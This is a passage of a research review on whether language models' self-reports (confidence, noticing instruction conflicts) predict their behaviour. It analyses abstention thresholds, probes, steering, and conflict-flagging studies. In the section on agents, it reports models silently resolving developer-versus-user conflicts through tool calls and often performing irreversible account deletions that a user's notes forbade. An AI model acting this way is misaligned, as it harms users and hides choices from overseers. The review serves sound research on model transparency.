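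### Stating the threshold

In phase 4, the prompt told models to silently estimate the chance that their answer was right. They were to answer if that chance was above a stated threshold, and otherwise to output "5" to seek advice from an oracle. The threshold ranged from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten.

GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its phase 1 confidence still predicted when it would abstain, with the two effects about equal in size. But it followed the threshold only loosely and leaned toward abstaining. At a confidence of 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer when the stated threshold was only 46%. The fitted curve implies that, at the same confidence, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% would increase abstention from about 53% to 80%. A model that followed the instruction exactly would go from 0% to 100%. Some of this discrepancy may come from measurement,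 since the silent estimate that GPT-4o compared with the threshold may differ from its log-probability confidence.

The same prompt had no reliable effect on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. Thirteen of the 20 produced abstention rates above 80% at that threshold, so the chosen wording was not unusual. Still, choosing a prompt this way makes a threshold effect more likely. The result shows that Gemma can follow a threshold under some wordings, but not how often it would under ordinary wording.

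Verbal and log-probability confidence both helped predict abstention, though they correlated with each other at only about 0.3 to 0.4. Kumaran and colleagues looked for a common source by training linear probes, which are simple regressions that predict a quantity from a model's activations. Probes on Gemma's activations just before it answered explained 39% of the variance in verbal confidence and 58% of the variance in log-probability confidence. Probes on activations at the end of the question, before the options appeared, explained almost none, so the information arises as the model processes the options. These results show that the activations contain information about both kinds of confidence, but not that the model uses it.

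### The decision-truth gap

If verbal confidence comes partly from the state that controls abstention, it may predict what a model will do better than it predicts whether the model is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran's solo follow-up, tests this. After stating its confidence, a model sees the question and its answer again and outputs A to send the answer to a fictitious user, or B to abstain. Because the choice is between two new letters, abstention no longer competes with the answers for the next token, which was one weakness of the earlier design.

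The *decision-truth gap* is the difference between two AUROCs:

gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

The measure of discrimination used so far is the AUROC for correctness. The AUROC for abstention is the chance that an answer the model commits to has higher confidence than one it withholds. If the gap between them (abstention minus correctness) is positive, confidence predicts the model's choice better than it predicts whether the answer is correct.

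The table shows the gaps for four models answering without written reasoning. SimpleQA is the set of four-option factual questions, and MMLU-Pro has harder science questions with ten options. Models stated their confidence as one of ten grades or as a number from 0 to 100.

| Questions | Model | Verbal, grades | Verbal, number | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Gemma 3 27B | +0.23 | +0.23 | +0.14 |
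| SimpleQA | Gemma 4 31B | +0.26 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o | +0.12 | +0.24 | +0.10 |
| SimpleQA | Qwen 3 235B | +0.10 | +0.25 | −0.06 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 3 27B | +0.12 | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 4 31B | +0.18 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | +0.14 | +0.20 | +0.02 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen 3 235B | +0.05 | +0.14 | −0.05 |

The median gap was +0.13 for confidence in grades and about +0.02 for log-probability confidence. Gemma 4's numerical confidence on MMLU-Pro is uninformative because it was 100 for more than 98% of answers.

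A positive gap doesn't by itself show that verbal confidence contains anything besides an estimate of correctness. The invented model B from the first section states a confidence of 0.9 on half its answers and 0.3 on the rest. These numbers are only estimates of correctness, and they are perfectly calibrated. If model B abstains whenever its confidence is below 0.5, its confidence predicts abstention without error, with an AUROC of 1, but predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.81. The gap is +0.19, about as large as many in the table.

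### Removing the evidence for the answer

Kumaran tried to separate these explanations by removing from verbal confidence whatever it shares with log-probability confidence, which predicted correctness better in these models. The method fits a straight line that predicts a model's verbal confidence from its log-probability confidence, then subtracts the prediction from each stated confidence to get the residual.

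Suppose the line predicts a stated confidence of 0.70 for answers whose log-probability confidence is 0.60. If the model states 0.85 for one such answer and 0.55 for another, the residuals are +0.15 and −0.15. If the model usually commits to answers with positive residuals and withholds those with negative ones, the residual predicts its choices. If answers with positive residuals are also right more often, the residual contains information about correctness that the log-probabilities don't.

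For confidence in grades, the residual predicted abstention in all eight combinations of model and question set, with a median AUROC of 0.64. It predicted correctness no better than guessing, with a median of 0.49. On SimpleQA, Gemma 4's verbal confidence kept about 90% of its power to predict abstention, while GPT-4o's kept only 17%. Kumaran also ran the analysis the other way, removing from log-probability confidence what it shares with verbal confidence. The remainder had a median AUROC of 0.69 for correctness and 0.63 for abstention.

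The paper compares two accounts of verbal confidence. In the first, it is a noisy estimate of correctness, and the model abstains when that estimate falls below a threshold. In the second, it also has a component that reflects the model's readiness to commit and is unrelated to correctness. According to the paper, the results favour the second account, because the residual should predict neither outcome under the first.

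This inference has a gap, because the first account, as the paper states it, also fits the data. Suppose verbal confidence is v = e + n, where e is the evidence for the answer and n is noise. If the model abstains when v is below a threshold t, it abstains when n is below t − e. Given two answers with the same evidence, the model is therefore more likely to withhold the one with the lower n. The noise would predict abstention but not correctness, as the residual did.

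The analysis does rule out that the report and the choice are separate readings of the same evidence, each with its own noise. If they were, the noise left in the report after controlling for the evidence would not have predicted the choice, but it did. The model's stated confidence was not in its input when it chose, so something besides the measured evidence must have influenced both. It could be a readiness to commit, as Kumaran proposes, or an error in the model's estimate of its own correctness that carries over from one prompt to the other. Either would be a shared cause, so the distinction matters little here.

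The shared influence could also come from the prompts, since both prompts show the question and the model's answer. An answer that looks implausible might lower the stated confidence and make abstention more likely. On SimpleQA, Kumaran controlled for how often GPT-4o got each question right over 20 runs, and this hardly changed the results for confidence in grades. But this controls only for a question's difficulty, and a question or answer may look doubtful for other reasons.

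The standard choice prompt contained the same cautionary wording as phase 2 of the earlier experiment. Removing that wording cut GPT-4o's abstention on SimpleQA from 72.2% to 34.6%, which confirms that abstention rates depend heavily on the prompt. The gaps remained, with medians of +0.16 for confidence in grades and +0.01 for log-probability confidence.

### Reasoning models and a second steering experiment

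The follow-up also tested four models that reason in writing before they answer (Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3 235B, Kimi K2 Think and GPT-oss-120B), each on four sets of questions. The gap for verbal confidence was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations, with a median of +0.16. The exception was Kimi K2 Think on Humanity's Last Exam.

Those gaps are harder to interpret. The confidence prompt and the choice prompt both included the model's reasoning, so a sentence such as "I'm not sure about this step" could have influenced both outputs. The shared cause would then be in the text rather than in the activations. The residual analysis is also less informative here, because log-probabilities are a poorer measure of evidence after a model has reasoned to an answer. In four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could measure log-probabilities, verbal confidence was a better guide to correctness than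 they were.

Kumaran trained probes on Gemma 4's activations in non-reasoning mode, just after the answer and before any mention of abstention. One probe predicted whether the model would later commit or abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. At the end of the question, a probe for the later choice reached at most 0.68, so most of the information about that choice emerges after the model has processed the options and an answer.

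Kumaran then steered Gemma 4 with a vector built from its confidence reports. The vector was the difference between the model's average activations on 100 correct answers with high verbal confidence and on 100 with low. He built a second vector the same way from log-probability confidence and removed the first vector's component along the second. If steering with the remainder changed whether the model abstained, the activations specific to verbal confidence must be able to affect abstention.

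Steering towards low confidence with this remainder increased abstention on 200 new questions. Steering towards high confidence reduced abstention by a smaller amount, possibly because Gemma 4 already abstained on few questions. The part specific to log-probability confidence also changed abstention. This experiment is better evidence for a shared cause than the steering of Gemma 3, because the vector came from stated confidence and not from the probability of abstaining. However, Kumaran used the lowest steering strength that reliably changed behaviour, and tested only one model. In Gemma 3, the two vectors were too similar to separate.

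### Whether the confidence is about the model

A model's report and its choice could share a cause that has little to do with the model itself. For example, a model might report lower confidence and abstain more often whenever a question mentions an obscure award. Its reports would then predict its choices, and steering might change both, but its confidence would only estimate how hard such questions are for language models in general.

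Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested for individuated metacognition, which they define as a model's capacity to assess its own capabilities on a particular question, without exercising them, in a way that goes beyond what a shared signal explains. They asked 20 models yes-or-no questions about items from six benchmarks and compared the replies with the models' performance. They asked some questions before an attempt, about whether the model could solve the item, and others after a correct answer, about whether the model could have solved it with less information.

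On factual questions, most of the variation in the replies fitted a single scale of difficulty. When two models disagreed about a question, the one that said yes was almost always the one that said yes more often overall. The models seemed to rank the questions in much the same order and differ mainly in the level of difficulty at which their answers changed. The pattern was clearest on general-knowledge questions and did not hold for mathematics and scientific programming.

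Even with a shared scale, each model could have some knowledge specific to it. If so, a model that says it can solve an item should do better on that item than a model that says it can't. Moran and Whiting tested this by comparing models in pairs and correlating, across items, the difference in confidence with the difference in performance. The correlations were barely higher than those from shuffled data, and the small excess disappeared once they controlled for differences in the models' overall accuracy. A model's confidence predicted other models' performance about as well as it predicted its own.

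The apparent exception in mathematics came entirely from pairs in which one model had reasoning training and the other did not. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models tried to solve it before answering. Moran and Whiting's definition excludes this because the model is using the ability it is supposed to assess. A user who only wants to know whether to trust the answer may not care how the model reached its assessment.

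They also found that a simple classifier predicted performance better than the model's own yes or no on three of the six benchmarks. The classifier used surface features of the text in which the model judged its ability, so that text contained information about uncertainty that the final reply did not.

Moran and Whiting's results don't contradict the abstention experiments. They asked whether a model could solve an item, or could have solved it with less information, while Kumaran and colleagues asked how likely a particular answer was to be right. A sense of difficulty that models share can also control when each model abstains, even though it can't help a user decide which of two models to ask.

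Ackerman, who tests models with games that avoid self-reports, reaches a more favourable conclusion. He finds increasingly strong evidence that frontier models introduced since early 2024 can assess and use their own confidence, though with limited resolution and only in some contexts. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as metacognition. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) finds little consensus on how to define or assess it. The steering results support metacognition if the term requires only that an internal signal of uncertainty guides a choice, but the evidence is much weaker if it requires information specific to the model.

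### Why the penalty tests gave a different answer

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that models use confidence to decide when to abstain. In RiskEval, models hardly abstained more as the penalty rose. Both findings can be true because they concern different parts of the curve from phase 2. The slope of the curve, which τ describes, determines whether a model abstains more on questions where it is less sure. Its response to a higher penalty depends on T, the point at which it switches from answering to abstaining.

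Take an invented model with T = 0.4 and τ = 0.1, and suppose that neither changes with the penalty.

| Confidence | Model's abstention rate at any penalty | Best choice at a penalty of 1 | Best choice at a penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | Answer | Abstain |
| 0.6 | 12% | Answer | Abstain |
| 0.4 | 50% | Abstain | Abstain |
| 0.2 | 88% | Abstain | Abstain |

With the penalty fixed, an experiment would show a strong link between this model's confidence and its abstention, and steering its confidence would change its choices. But raising the penalty from 1 to 10 would not change its behavior, and it would still answer nearly every question at a confidence of 0.9 or 0.6. If most of its stated confidences were that high, it would rarely abstain.

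Gemini 3 Flash, which was tested in both RiskEval and Kumaran's follow-up, behaves somewhat like this. In the follow-up, it abstained on 22.8% of the questions from Humanity's Last Exam that it had answered wrongly and 7.1% of those it had answered correctly. Its verbal confidence predicted whether it would abstain with an AUROC of about 0.71. But it still committed to more than three-quarters of its wrong answers, despite a prompt that urged caution. In RiskEval, its choices on questions from the same exam agreed with the points rule only 40% of the time at high penalties.

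In Phase 4, GPT-4o did abstain more when the stated threshold rose, which seems to complicate this, but the prompt gave the threshold as a percentage. With a penalty of 10, a model must work out that it should answer only when its confidence is above 91%, and then treat the points as a reason to do so. That extra step doesn't fully explain the difficulty, because the small models that Moon tested barely responded to thresholds stated outright, Gemma 3 needed a different prompt before it responded, and even GPT-4o adjusted only partially.

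Neither set of experiments measured both T and τ as the penalty changed. An experiment that did so would record confidence before any mention of abstention, ask the same questions at several penalties, and estimate T and τ at each one. If τ stayed small and T did not change, a developer could leave the model's uncertainty estimates alone and work on how it responds to penalties, or have software apply the threshold. If confidence stopped predicting abstention as the penalty rose, moving the threshold would not be enough.

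## Do models that notice a contradiction act differently?

Researchers can put two incompatible instructions in a prompt and check whether models handle the conflict better when they point it out. In the early experiment that allows this comparison, two Llama models followed the higher-priority instruction more often when they mentioned the conflict, but even then they usually failed to follow it. The other four models showed no clear difference.

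### Scoring the remark and the choice

Suppose a system message, which carries the developer's instructions, tells a model to write at least ten sentences. The user then asks for a blog post about a trip to Japan in fewer than five. The developer's instruction is supposed to take priority. The response needs two scores. The first is *flagged* if the response acknowledges the conflict and *silent* if it doesn't. The second is which limit the blog post meets, whatever the model said about the conflict.

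The scorer has to remove the model's acknowledgment of the contradiction before checking the rest of the response. Otherwise, an acknowledgment in ordinary capitalisation would break a rule that the whole response must be in capitals, even if the blog post followed it. The scorer also has to decide in advance how to score a model that asks which limit to use instead of writing the blog post.

The useful comparison is between how often a model follows the system message when it flags a conflict and how often it does so when it doesn't flag one. Overall rates can't replace this comparison, because a model might flag 20% of conflicts and obey the system message in 20% of responses without ever doing both in the same response.

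### Six checkable conflicts

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, ran this kind of test on six models, all since superseded. They combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of constraints that code can check:

- English or French
- all capitals or all lowercase
- at least 300 words or fewer than 50
- at least ten sentences or fewer than five
- including or avoiding two keywords
- using the word "like" at least five times or fewer than twice

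Each constraint appeared in the system message in half of its pair's prompts, for a total of 1,200 prompts. The researchers also wrote a longer version of each prompt with more context.

When given one constraint at a time, the models satisfied it in 75% to 91% of responses. When two constraints conflicted in the short prompts, the models followed the system message in only 7% to 47% of responses. They seldom mentioned the conflict. Llama 3.1 70B mentioned it most often, in 20.3% of responses, and Qwen 2.5 7B least often, in 0.1%.

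Geng and colleagues report how often flagged responses followed the system message, but not how often silent ones did. The missing figure follows from the others. If p is the share of responses that are flagged, then

overall obedience = p × obedience when flagged + (1 − p) × obedience when silent

On the short prompts, Llama 3.1 70B obeyed in 14.2% of all responses. It flagged the contradiction in 20.3% of responses and obeyed in 30.7% of those. It therefore obeyed in about 10% of the responses that did not flag the contradiction, calculated as (0.142 − 0.203 × 0.307) / 0.797.

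This assumes that the flagged responses came from the short prompts, which the paper does not specify. If they came equally from the short and long prompts, the silent rate would be about 12%. But a single set seems more likely, because the published percentages for every model correspond to whole numbers of responses out of 1,200, the size of one set. If the two sets had been pooled, every count out of 2,400 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini would have to be even, which would be a coincidence. The single set is probably the short prompts, since the paper uses those when it compares these results with later interventions. The table gives the silent rate for both possibilities.

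| Model | Flagged responses | Obeyed when flagged | Obeyed when silent, if short prompts | Obeyed when silent, if long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1 | 0% | 10.1% | 8.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 191 | 20.4% | 4.2% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 244 | 30.7% | 10.0% | 14.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32 | 50.0% | 19.5% | 40.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26 | 46.2% | 42.6% | 41.7% |
| GPT-4o | 144 | 47.9% | 46.9% | 34.2% |

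Both Llama models obeyed at least twice as often when they flagged the conflict, whether the figures cover the short prompts or the long ones. GPT-4o shows almost no difference if the figures cover the short prompts and a moderate one if they cover the long ones. Claude's 50% comes from 16 of 32 responses, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 34% to 66%. Qwen's 0% comes from a single response, which is too few to support any conclusion.

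### What the models did instead

GPT-4o flagged 144 conflicts. It then followed only the user's instruction in one case and satisfied neither instruction in 74. Geng and colleagues suggest that it so rarely followed the user's instruction alone because OpenAI trains its models to rank developers' instructions above users'. They don't report how often GPT-4o followed only the user's instruction overall, so we cannot calculate whether it did so more often when it didn't flag the conflict.

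The "neither" category includes failed attempts to follow one instruction as well as attempts to satisfy both, such as a reply in English with a French translation. A user might prefer that reply to one that silently drops an instruction, yet it counts as a failure. Requests for clarification are also hard to score. If a response consists only of such a request, removing the request leaves an empty text, which could count as obeying a 50-word limit that the model never tried to meet.

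A model may also notice a conflict without identifying which instruction takes priority. Geng and colleagues tested this by putting both constraints in one message, labelling them "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2", and telling the model to follow the first. The four larger models then followed the right constraint in 71% to 81% of responses, compared with 14% to 47% when only the system message signalled priority. These models could usually produce the required text when the rule was explicit, so much of the original failure came from how the prompt expressed the priority.

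### Why flagged and silent responses are not comparable groups

The difference in the Llama models does not show that flagging a conflict made them obey the system message, because whatever leads a model to flag a conflict may also make that message easier to follow. Suppose a model faces 600 language conflicts and 600 word-count conflicts, and flagging has no effect on how it responds to either kind.

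| Conflict | Obeyed when flagged | Obeyed when silent |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 120 of 300 (40%) | 120 of 300 (40%) |
| Word count | 3 of 60 (5%) | 27 of 540 (5%) |
| Both together | 123 of 360 (34%) | 147 of 840 (18%) |

Within each kind of conflict, the model obeys equally often whether or not it flags the conflict. Across all kinds combined, it seems to obey almost twice as often when it flags the conflict, because it mostly flags the kinds in which it obeys more often anyway.

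Models' behavior varies by type of conflict. In the experiment by Geng and colleagues, all six models tended to write in lowercase, produce more than ten sentences and avoid the keywords, whichever constraint had priority. When the system message required what a model already tended to do, the model could obey without resolving the conflict. Models' ability to detect a conflict also varies by type. In *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much better at detecting conflicts between two constraints of the same kind, such as two length limits, than between constraints of different kinds, such as a required phrase and a required style.

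The position of an instruction can also determine whether a model follows it. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, kept the wording of instructions fixed and changed where they appeared. When two conflicting lines were in the same message, 14 open-weight models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either line. When the lines were in separate messages, that share fell to between 23% and 63%. A study by He and colleagues found the opposite order within a single message, with models more likely to follow constraints that came later. The two studies used different models and prompts, so neither order is a general rule, but both show that position needs to be the same in the groups being compared.

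A fairer comparison would sample many responses to the same prompt and compare those that mention the conflict with those that don't. This removes differences between prompts, but not differences between samples. A response that happens to start by discussing the system message may be more likely both to mention the conflict and to obey. Only assigning the acknowledgment at random would separate its effect from such causes. Because a model generates text in order, an acknowledgment can affect only the text after it, so one at the end cannot influence the blog post.

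### Stopping to ask

When two instructions come from the same user, neither has priority, and asking which one to follow may be better than choosing. He and colleagues built a benchmark for this case by writing 100 detailed instructions for tasks such as emails and travel plans, then adding constraints that contradicted existing ones. One of the resulting instructions asked for an email with exactly five sentences and also at least ten. They sorted responses by whether the model ignored the conflict, asked for clarification, or mentioned the conflict and resolved it itself.

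When an instruction contained one or two conflicts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged them in 45% of responses. In 36% it asked for clarification and waited for the user's reply before writing, and in 9% it resolved the conflict itself. So in four out of five flagged responses, it acted differently than when it flagged nothing. GPT-4o answered without mentioning a conflict in 97.5% of cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 32% of instructions with one or two conflicts and 64% of those with five or six, where the problem was more obvious.

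This is the clearest case of an acknowledgment going with a change in behaviour, but part of the link comes from the definitions. Asking for clarification of a conflict counts as both acknowledging it and acting on it, so a silent response can't include such a request. Claude often stops when it mentions a conflict, but the result doesn't show that mentioning the conflict improves its choices when it goes on to write the email. Testing that would require comparing silent responses with the 9% in which Claude resolved the conflict itself.

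### Recognising a conflict when asked

When a model doesn't mention a contradiction, it may have missed it, or it may have noticed it and carried on. Researchers often test this by asking the model directly. *Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026) gave five small and mid-sized models a system prompt with two opposed personas, such as a cost-conscious buyer and a commission-driven seller. The prompt gave both personas equal authority and included no rule for choosing between them. When asked whether both personas could be satisfied together, the models acknowledged a conflict in 72% of responses. When given ordinary tasks under the same personas, they called the two incompatible in only 22% of responses. They mentioned some tension in another 36% and none in 42%.

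The 72% and 22% rates come from different prompts and are not paired item by item, so the 50-point gap between them does not measure how often a model noticed a conflict and did not mention it. For each pair of personas, the 72% is based on a single question about compatibility, while the 22% is based on 20 tasks. Some of those tasks may barely have brought out the conflict. The direct question may also have alerted the models to conflicts they had missed.

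The direct question also can't show whether a model distinguishes real conflicts from imaginary ones, because all eight pairs of personas were opposed. Llama 3.1 8B acknowledged nearly all of these conflicts when asked, but a model that always said "incompatible" would do even better. He and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about instructions with and without conflicts. They report F1, a score that is high only if a model finds most of the real conflicts and raises few false alarms. DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87.3%, so these models could recognise most conflicts. Llama 3.1 8B scored 65.9%, about what a model would get by reporting a conflict every time.

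The experiment by He and colleagues is also better evidence that models can recognise conflicts they don't report, because it tested detection and reporting on the same instructions. When asked, Qwen 2.5 32B detected nearly all instructions with more than two conflicts, but it seldom mentioned the conflicts when carrying out those instructions. Even so, answering a yes-or-no question about an instruction is a different task from following it, and the model may never check for conflicts unless asked.

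Models told to check for conflicts may also ask for clarification when there are none. When He and colleagues added a prompt telling models to look for conflicts and ask for clarification, GPT-4o did so for about 96% of instructions with one conflict, up from 1%, but also for about 40% of instructions with none. If one instruction in ten contained a conflict, only about a fifth of GPT-4o's requests for clarification would be justified. Claude 3.5 Haiku was more selective, asking for clarification on about 84% of the conflicting instructions and 22% of the others. A model can therefore acknowledge more conflicts because it reports them more readily, as well as because it detects them better.

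### Choosing between equal instructions

Lee and colleagues used a judge model, chosen from five candidates, to label how each response dealt with the two personas and which one it favoured. They could not score obedience because neither persona had priority. The model being tested mainly took one side in 45% of responses, blended the two in 30%, answered as each in turn in 23%, and declined or asked which to follow in 2%.

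Of 4,348 responses labelled as compromises, 35% still favoured one persona. The lean was strongest for the buyer and seller, where 62% of the compromises favoured the buyer. A second judge model put the overall share at 54%, so the exact share depends on which model does the labelling. One pair can be checked without a judge by counting the numbers in the text. Models told to be both an exacting analyst and a plain-speaking explainer used far fewer numbers than models told to be the analyst alone.

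These results complicate the idea that a model that notices a conflict should act on it. A response that takes the buyer's side breaks no rule whether or not it flags the conflict, but flagging it lets the user know there was a choice. A fair test of whether acknowledgment affects behaviour would measure changes in the mix of responses, such as more answers that present both sides separately. That mix also depends on the prompt. Describing the personas one after the other made separate answers more common, and leaving out their names made one-sided answers more common. These changes were almost nine times as large as those caused by rewording a single format.

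### Differences between model families

Two larger studies from 2026 include newer models. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 41 conflicts between system and user instructions. It measured the effect of the system message as how often a model followed an instruction in the system message, minus how often it followed the same instruction when both conflicting instructions were in the user's message. A positive value means that the system message gave the instruction extra authority.

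| Model | Flagged responses | Effect of the system message |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 34.3% | +0.02 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 15.2% | +0.19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.3% | −0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.9% | −0.29 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.1% | +0.45 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 1.0% | −0.03 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.4% | −0.15 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.3% | +0.20 |

Models that flag more conflicts do not generally give the system message more authority. Gemma 3 27B flagged by far the most conflicts and showed almost no effect, while Gemma 4 31B flagged few and showed the largest effect. A model can therefore have good control even if it rarely acknowledges conflicts, perhaps because a firm rule for resolving them makes it less necessary to comment on them.

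Balp-Straffon and colleagues also argue that the two models that flag conflicts most often act differently after doing so. They say Gemma 4 E4B tends to follow the system message, while Gemma 3 27B picks a side more or less at random. But they support this with each model's overall figures, without separating flagged from silent responses. Gemma 3's near-zero effect means only that moving an instruction to the system message made little difference overall, not that the model chose each side half the time. The effect could be near zero even if Gemma 3 favoured the system message whenever it flagged a conflict and the user whenever it didn't. Gemma 3's prompt format has no separate system role and places the developer's text in the user's turn, so the model may have had no way to tell which instruction had priority.

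The second study found too few acknowledgments for such a comparison to explain much of the models' behaviour. Laddha and colleagues collected almost 1.9 million replies across 26 combinations of model and reasoning mode. Using a keyword search, they found that at most 2.92% of replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions also flagged the conflict or hedged. This figure excludes replies that followed neither instruction, some of which may be cases where a model stopped because of the conflict. The exclusion could matter for the gpt-oss models, which often took no action. When gpt-oss-120b followed one of the two instructions, it chose the developer's 76% of the time, but it did so in only 51% of all usable replies, including those that followed neither. A study of flagging should report what happened in all replies, because a model that stops to ask would otherwise be left out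 of the results.

### When silence is uninformative

Researchers have even less opportunity to see whether a model has noticed a conflict when it acts as an agent through software tools. Pandey (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, gave agents notes saved from a user's past sessions that conflicted with "skill" files, which contain a developer's standard procedures. In one of the 52 scenarios, the notes show that the user always deploys an application to one server address, while the skill file requires another. The user just asks the agent to start the deployment. The address the model passes to the deployment tool shows which source it followed.

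Three open-weight models resolved the conflict through a tool call in 887 runs, and in 876 of those they produced no text. The 876 runs can't show whether the models noticed the conflict, because a model that has learned to return only a tool call wouldn't mention a conflict whether or not it had noticed it. Pandey calls disclosure structurally unavailable in this format, which is slightly too strong, since the other 11 runs did include text.

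Pandey found no disclosure of the conflict in 89% of all 1,383 runs. This figure comes from keyword rules, which can miss acknowledgments in unexpected wording. Pandey describes it as a lower bound on silence, but missed acknowledgments would make the true rate of silence lower than 89%.

Of the three models, only GPT-OSS-20B stopped to ask for confirmation in the standard version of the test. It did so without acting in 31 of the 79 runs where it produced text. It was also the most cautious when a user's notes forbade an irreversible action that a skill file required, such as deleting accounts. It took the action in 28% of those runs, compared with 97% for Llama 3.3 70B. As with Claude's requests for clarification, asking and not acting are partly linked by definition. Pandey counts a response as asking only if the model has not called a tool, and in these scenarios not calling the tool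 counts as following the user's notes.

Pandey then added a sentence giving skill files absolute precedence. GPT-OSS-20B took the action the notes forbade more often, in 90% of runs, and asked for confirmation less often, in 11 of 53 runs with text. Both changes were worse for the user. The new sentence gave the model a rule for resolving contradictions, so it had less reason to ask, and the drop in requests doesn't mean that it noticed fewer of them.

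A model's activations can sometimes provide evidence that its text does not. Llama 3.1 8B said almost nothing about the conflicts between its instructions, but Balp-Straffon and colleagues could predict how it would resolve them by training probes on its activations just before it began to respond. A probe predicted which instruction the model would follow with 97% accuracy, averaged over the two outcomes, compared with 80% for a classifier given only the type of conflict and the style of the prompt. Steering the activations also raised obedience to the system message from 13% to 53% on four conflicts. However, the probe doesn't test whether the model represents that the instructions conflict, which would require comparing conflicting prompts with compatible ones.

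### Contradictions with documents and earlier answers

In the studies above, models had to choose between instructions, but a document can also contradict what a model believes. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested eight models on factual questions, half about famous subjects and half about obscure ones. After a model answered, a new message cited a source that gave a different, false answer. The model then had to reason step by step, rate its confidence from 1 to 5 and answer again. In another version, the prompt told the model to rely on its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

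The same model sometimes accepted the document's answer to an obscure question in one version and rejected it in the other, with little change in its reasoning. In one case, the document wrongly called the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki a politician. Both times, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled that Seki was an astronomer who had co-discovered a comet, and stated a confidence of 4. In one response, it suggested that there might be another Tsutomu Seki who was a politician, and partly accepted the document's answer. In the other, it said the claim did not fit what it knew, and rejected it. The contradiction was visible in both responses, so noticing it did not determine whether the model accepted the answer.

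Across 71 such pairs, the similarity between the two passages of reasoning averaged 0.784, compared with 0.817 when the model gave the same answer both times and 0.140 for unrelated questions. This is suggestive, but the similarity measure mainly reflects whether texts cover the same topic, and one decisive sentence may hardly change it. Jeripity Venkata also removed phrases such as "based on my knowledge" before comparing the passages, which deletes some of the wording that would show a real difference. The two prompts also gave different advice about what to trust, so changing the answer could be a sensible response to them.

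On obscure questions, the models' confidence ratings weakly predicted whether a model would follow the document or keep its own answer, although for Claude the direction of the relationship reversed between prompts. The models gave each rating in the same response as the final answer, just before it, so they may have chosen the answer to match the rating, as in the contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues. The analysis also excluded responses that matched neither the document nor the correct answer, which made up 22% to 51% of responses on obscure questions, depending on the model. These included hedges and responses with more than one answer, which are reasonable ways to act on a contradiction that a model cannot resolve.

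In the first version of the test, the document contradicted an answer that appeared in the conversation as the model's own. A self-contradiction is different because both claims come from the model, with no new source to trust or reject. Cacioli's battery produced a possible example when DeepSeek-R1 withdrew an answer and also bet that it was correct, but nobody showed the model the two responses and asked it to reconcile them. The experiments above therefore don't show whether a model that admits to contradicting itself then revises either claim.

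A test could ask a model for the same fact in two ways and keep the cases where its answers disagree. It would then show the model both answers, ask whether they are compatible, and ask the two original questions again. The new answers would need to be scored separately for agreement and correctness, because a model can remove a contradiction by settling on the false claim. Pairs of answers that already agreed would serve as a control, since Ackerman found that models often change an answer when simply asked again. In a second control, the model would see both answers but not be asked whether they are compatible. If it revised its answers just as often there, then acknowledging the contradiction did not make revision more likely.

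## Do answers to questionnaires predict rated behaviour?

The self-reports discussed so far each concern a particular answer, conflict or task. In a questionnaire, a model instead describes itself in general by responding to statements such as "I tend to hedge". If these descriptions were accurate, a developer could use a few questions to predict how a model would behave in untested situations. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that models describe themselves fairly consistently, but that their descriptions rarely predict what they do in a separate conversation.

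### General descriptions and single acts

A general description of a model's behaviour can be accurate and still be a poor guide to any one response. Suppose one model hedges in 70% of its responses and another in 50%. If we take one response from each, there is a 35% chance that only the first model hedges (0.7 × 0.5), a 15% chance that only the second does, and a 50% chance that both hedge or neither does. With 100 responses from each, the first model would almost always hedge more often. Unlike a general description, a report about a single answer can also reflect how hard that question is.

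The same is true of people. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which broad personality traits rarely correlate with a specific behaviour at more than about .20, while intentions to do a specific thing correlate with doing it at about .47. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that one measure accounts for in the other, here about 4% and 22%. A fair test therefore either averages behaviour over many situations or uses more specific questions.

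Researchers can change one model's settings and see whether its self-reports and behaviour change together, or they can compare different models. The two methods could give different results, because a model's answers might not reflect small changes in its own behaviour but still correctly indicate that it is more cautious than other models.

### Personality questionnaires

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 chat models two questionnaires designed for people. One measures the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and the other measures self-regulation. The models ranged from the very small Qwen2.5 1.5B to GPT-4o. They also did four tasks adapted from psychology:

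- **Risk-taking:** deciding how many of 32 cards to turn over, when some cards earn points and others lose them
- **Social bias:** matching names from two social groups with good or bad attributes
- **Honesty:** stating confidence in an answer, then stating it again on review
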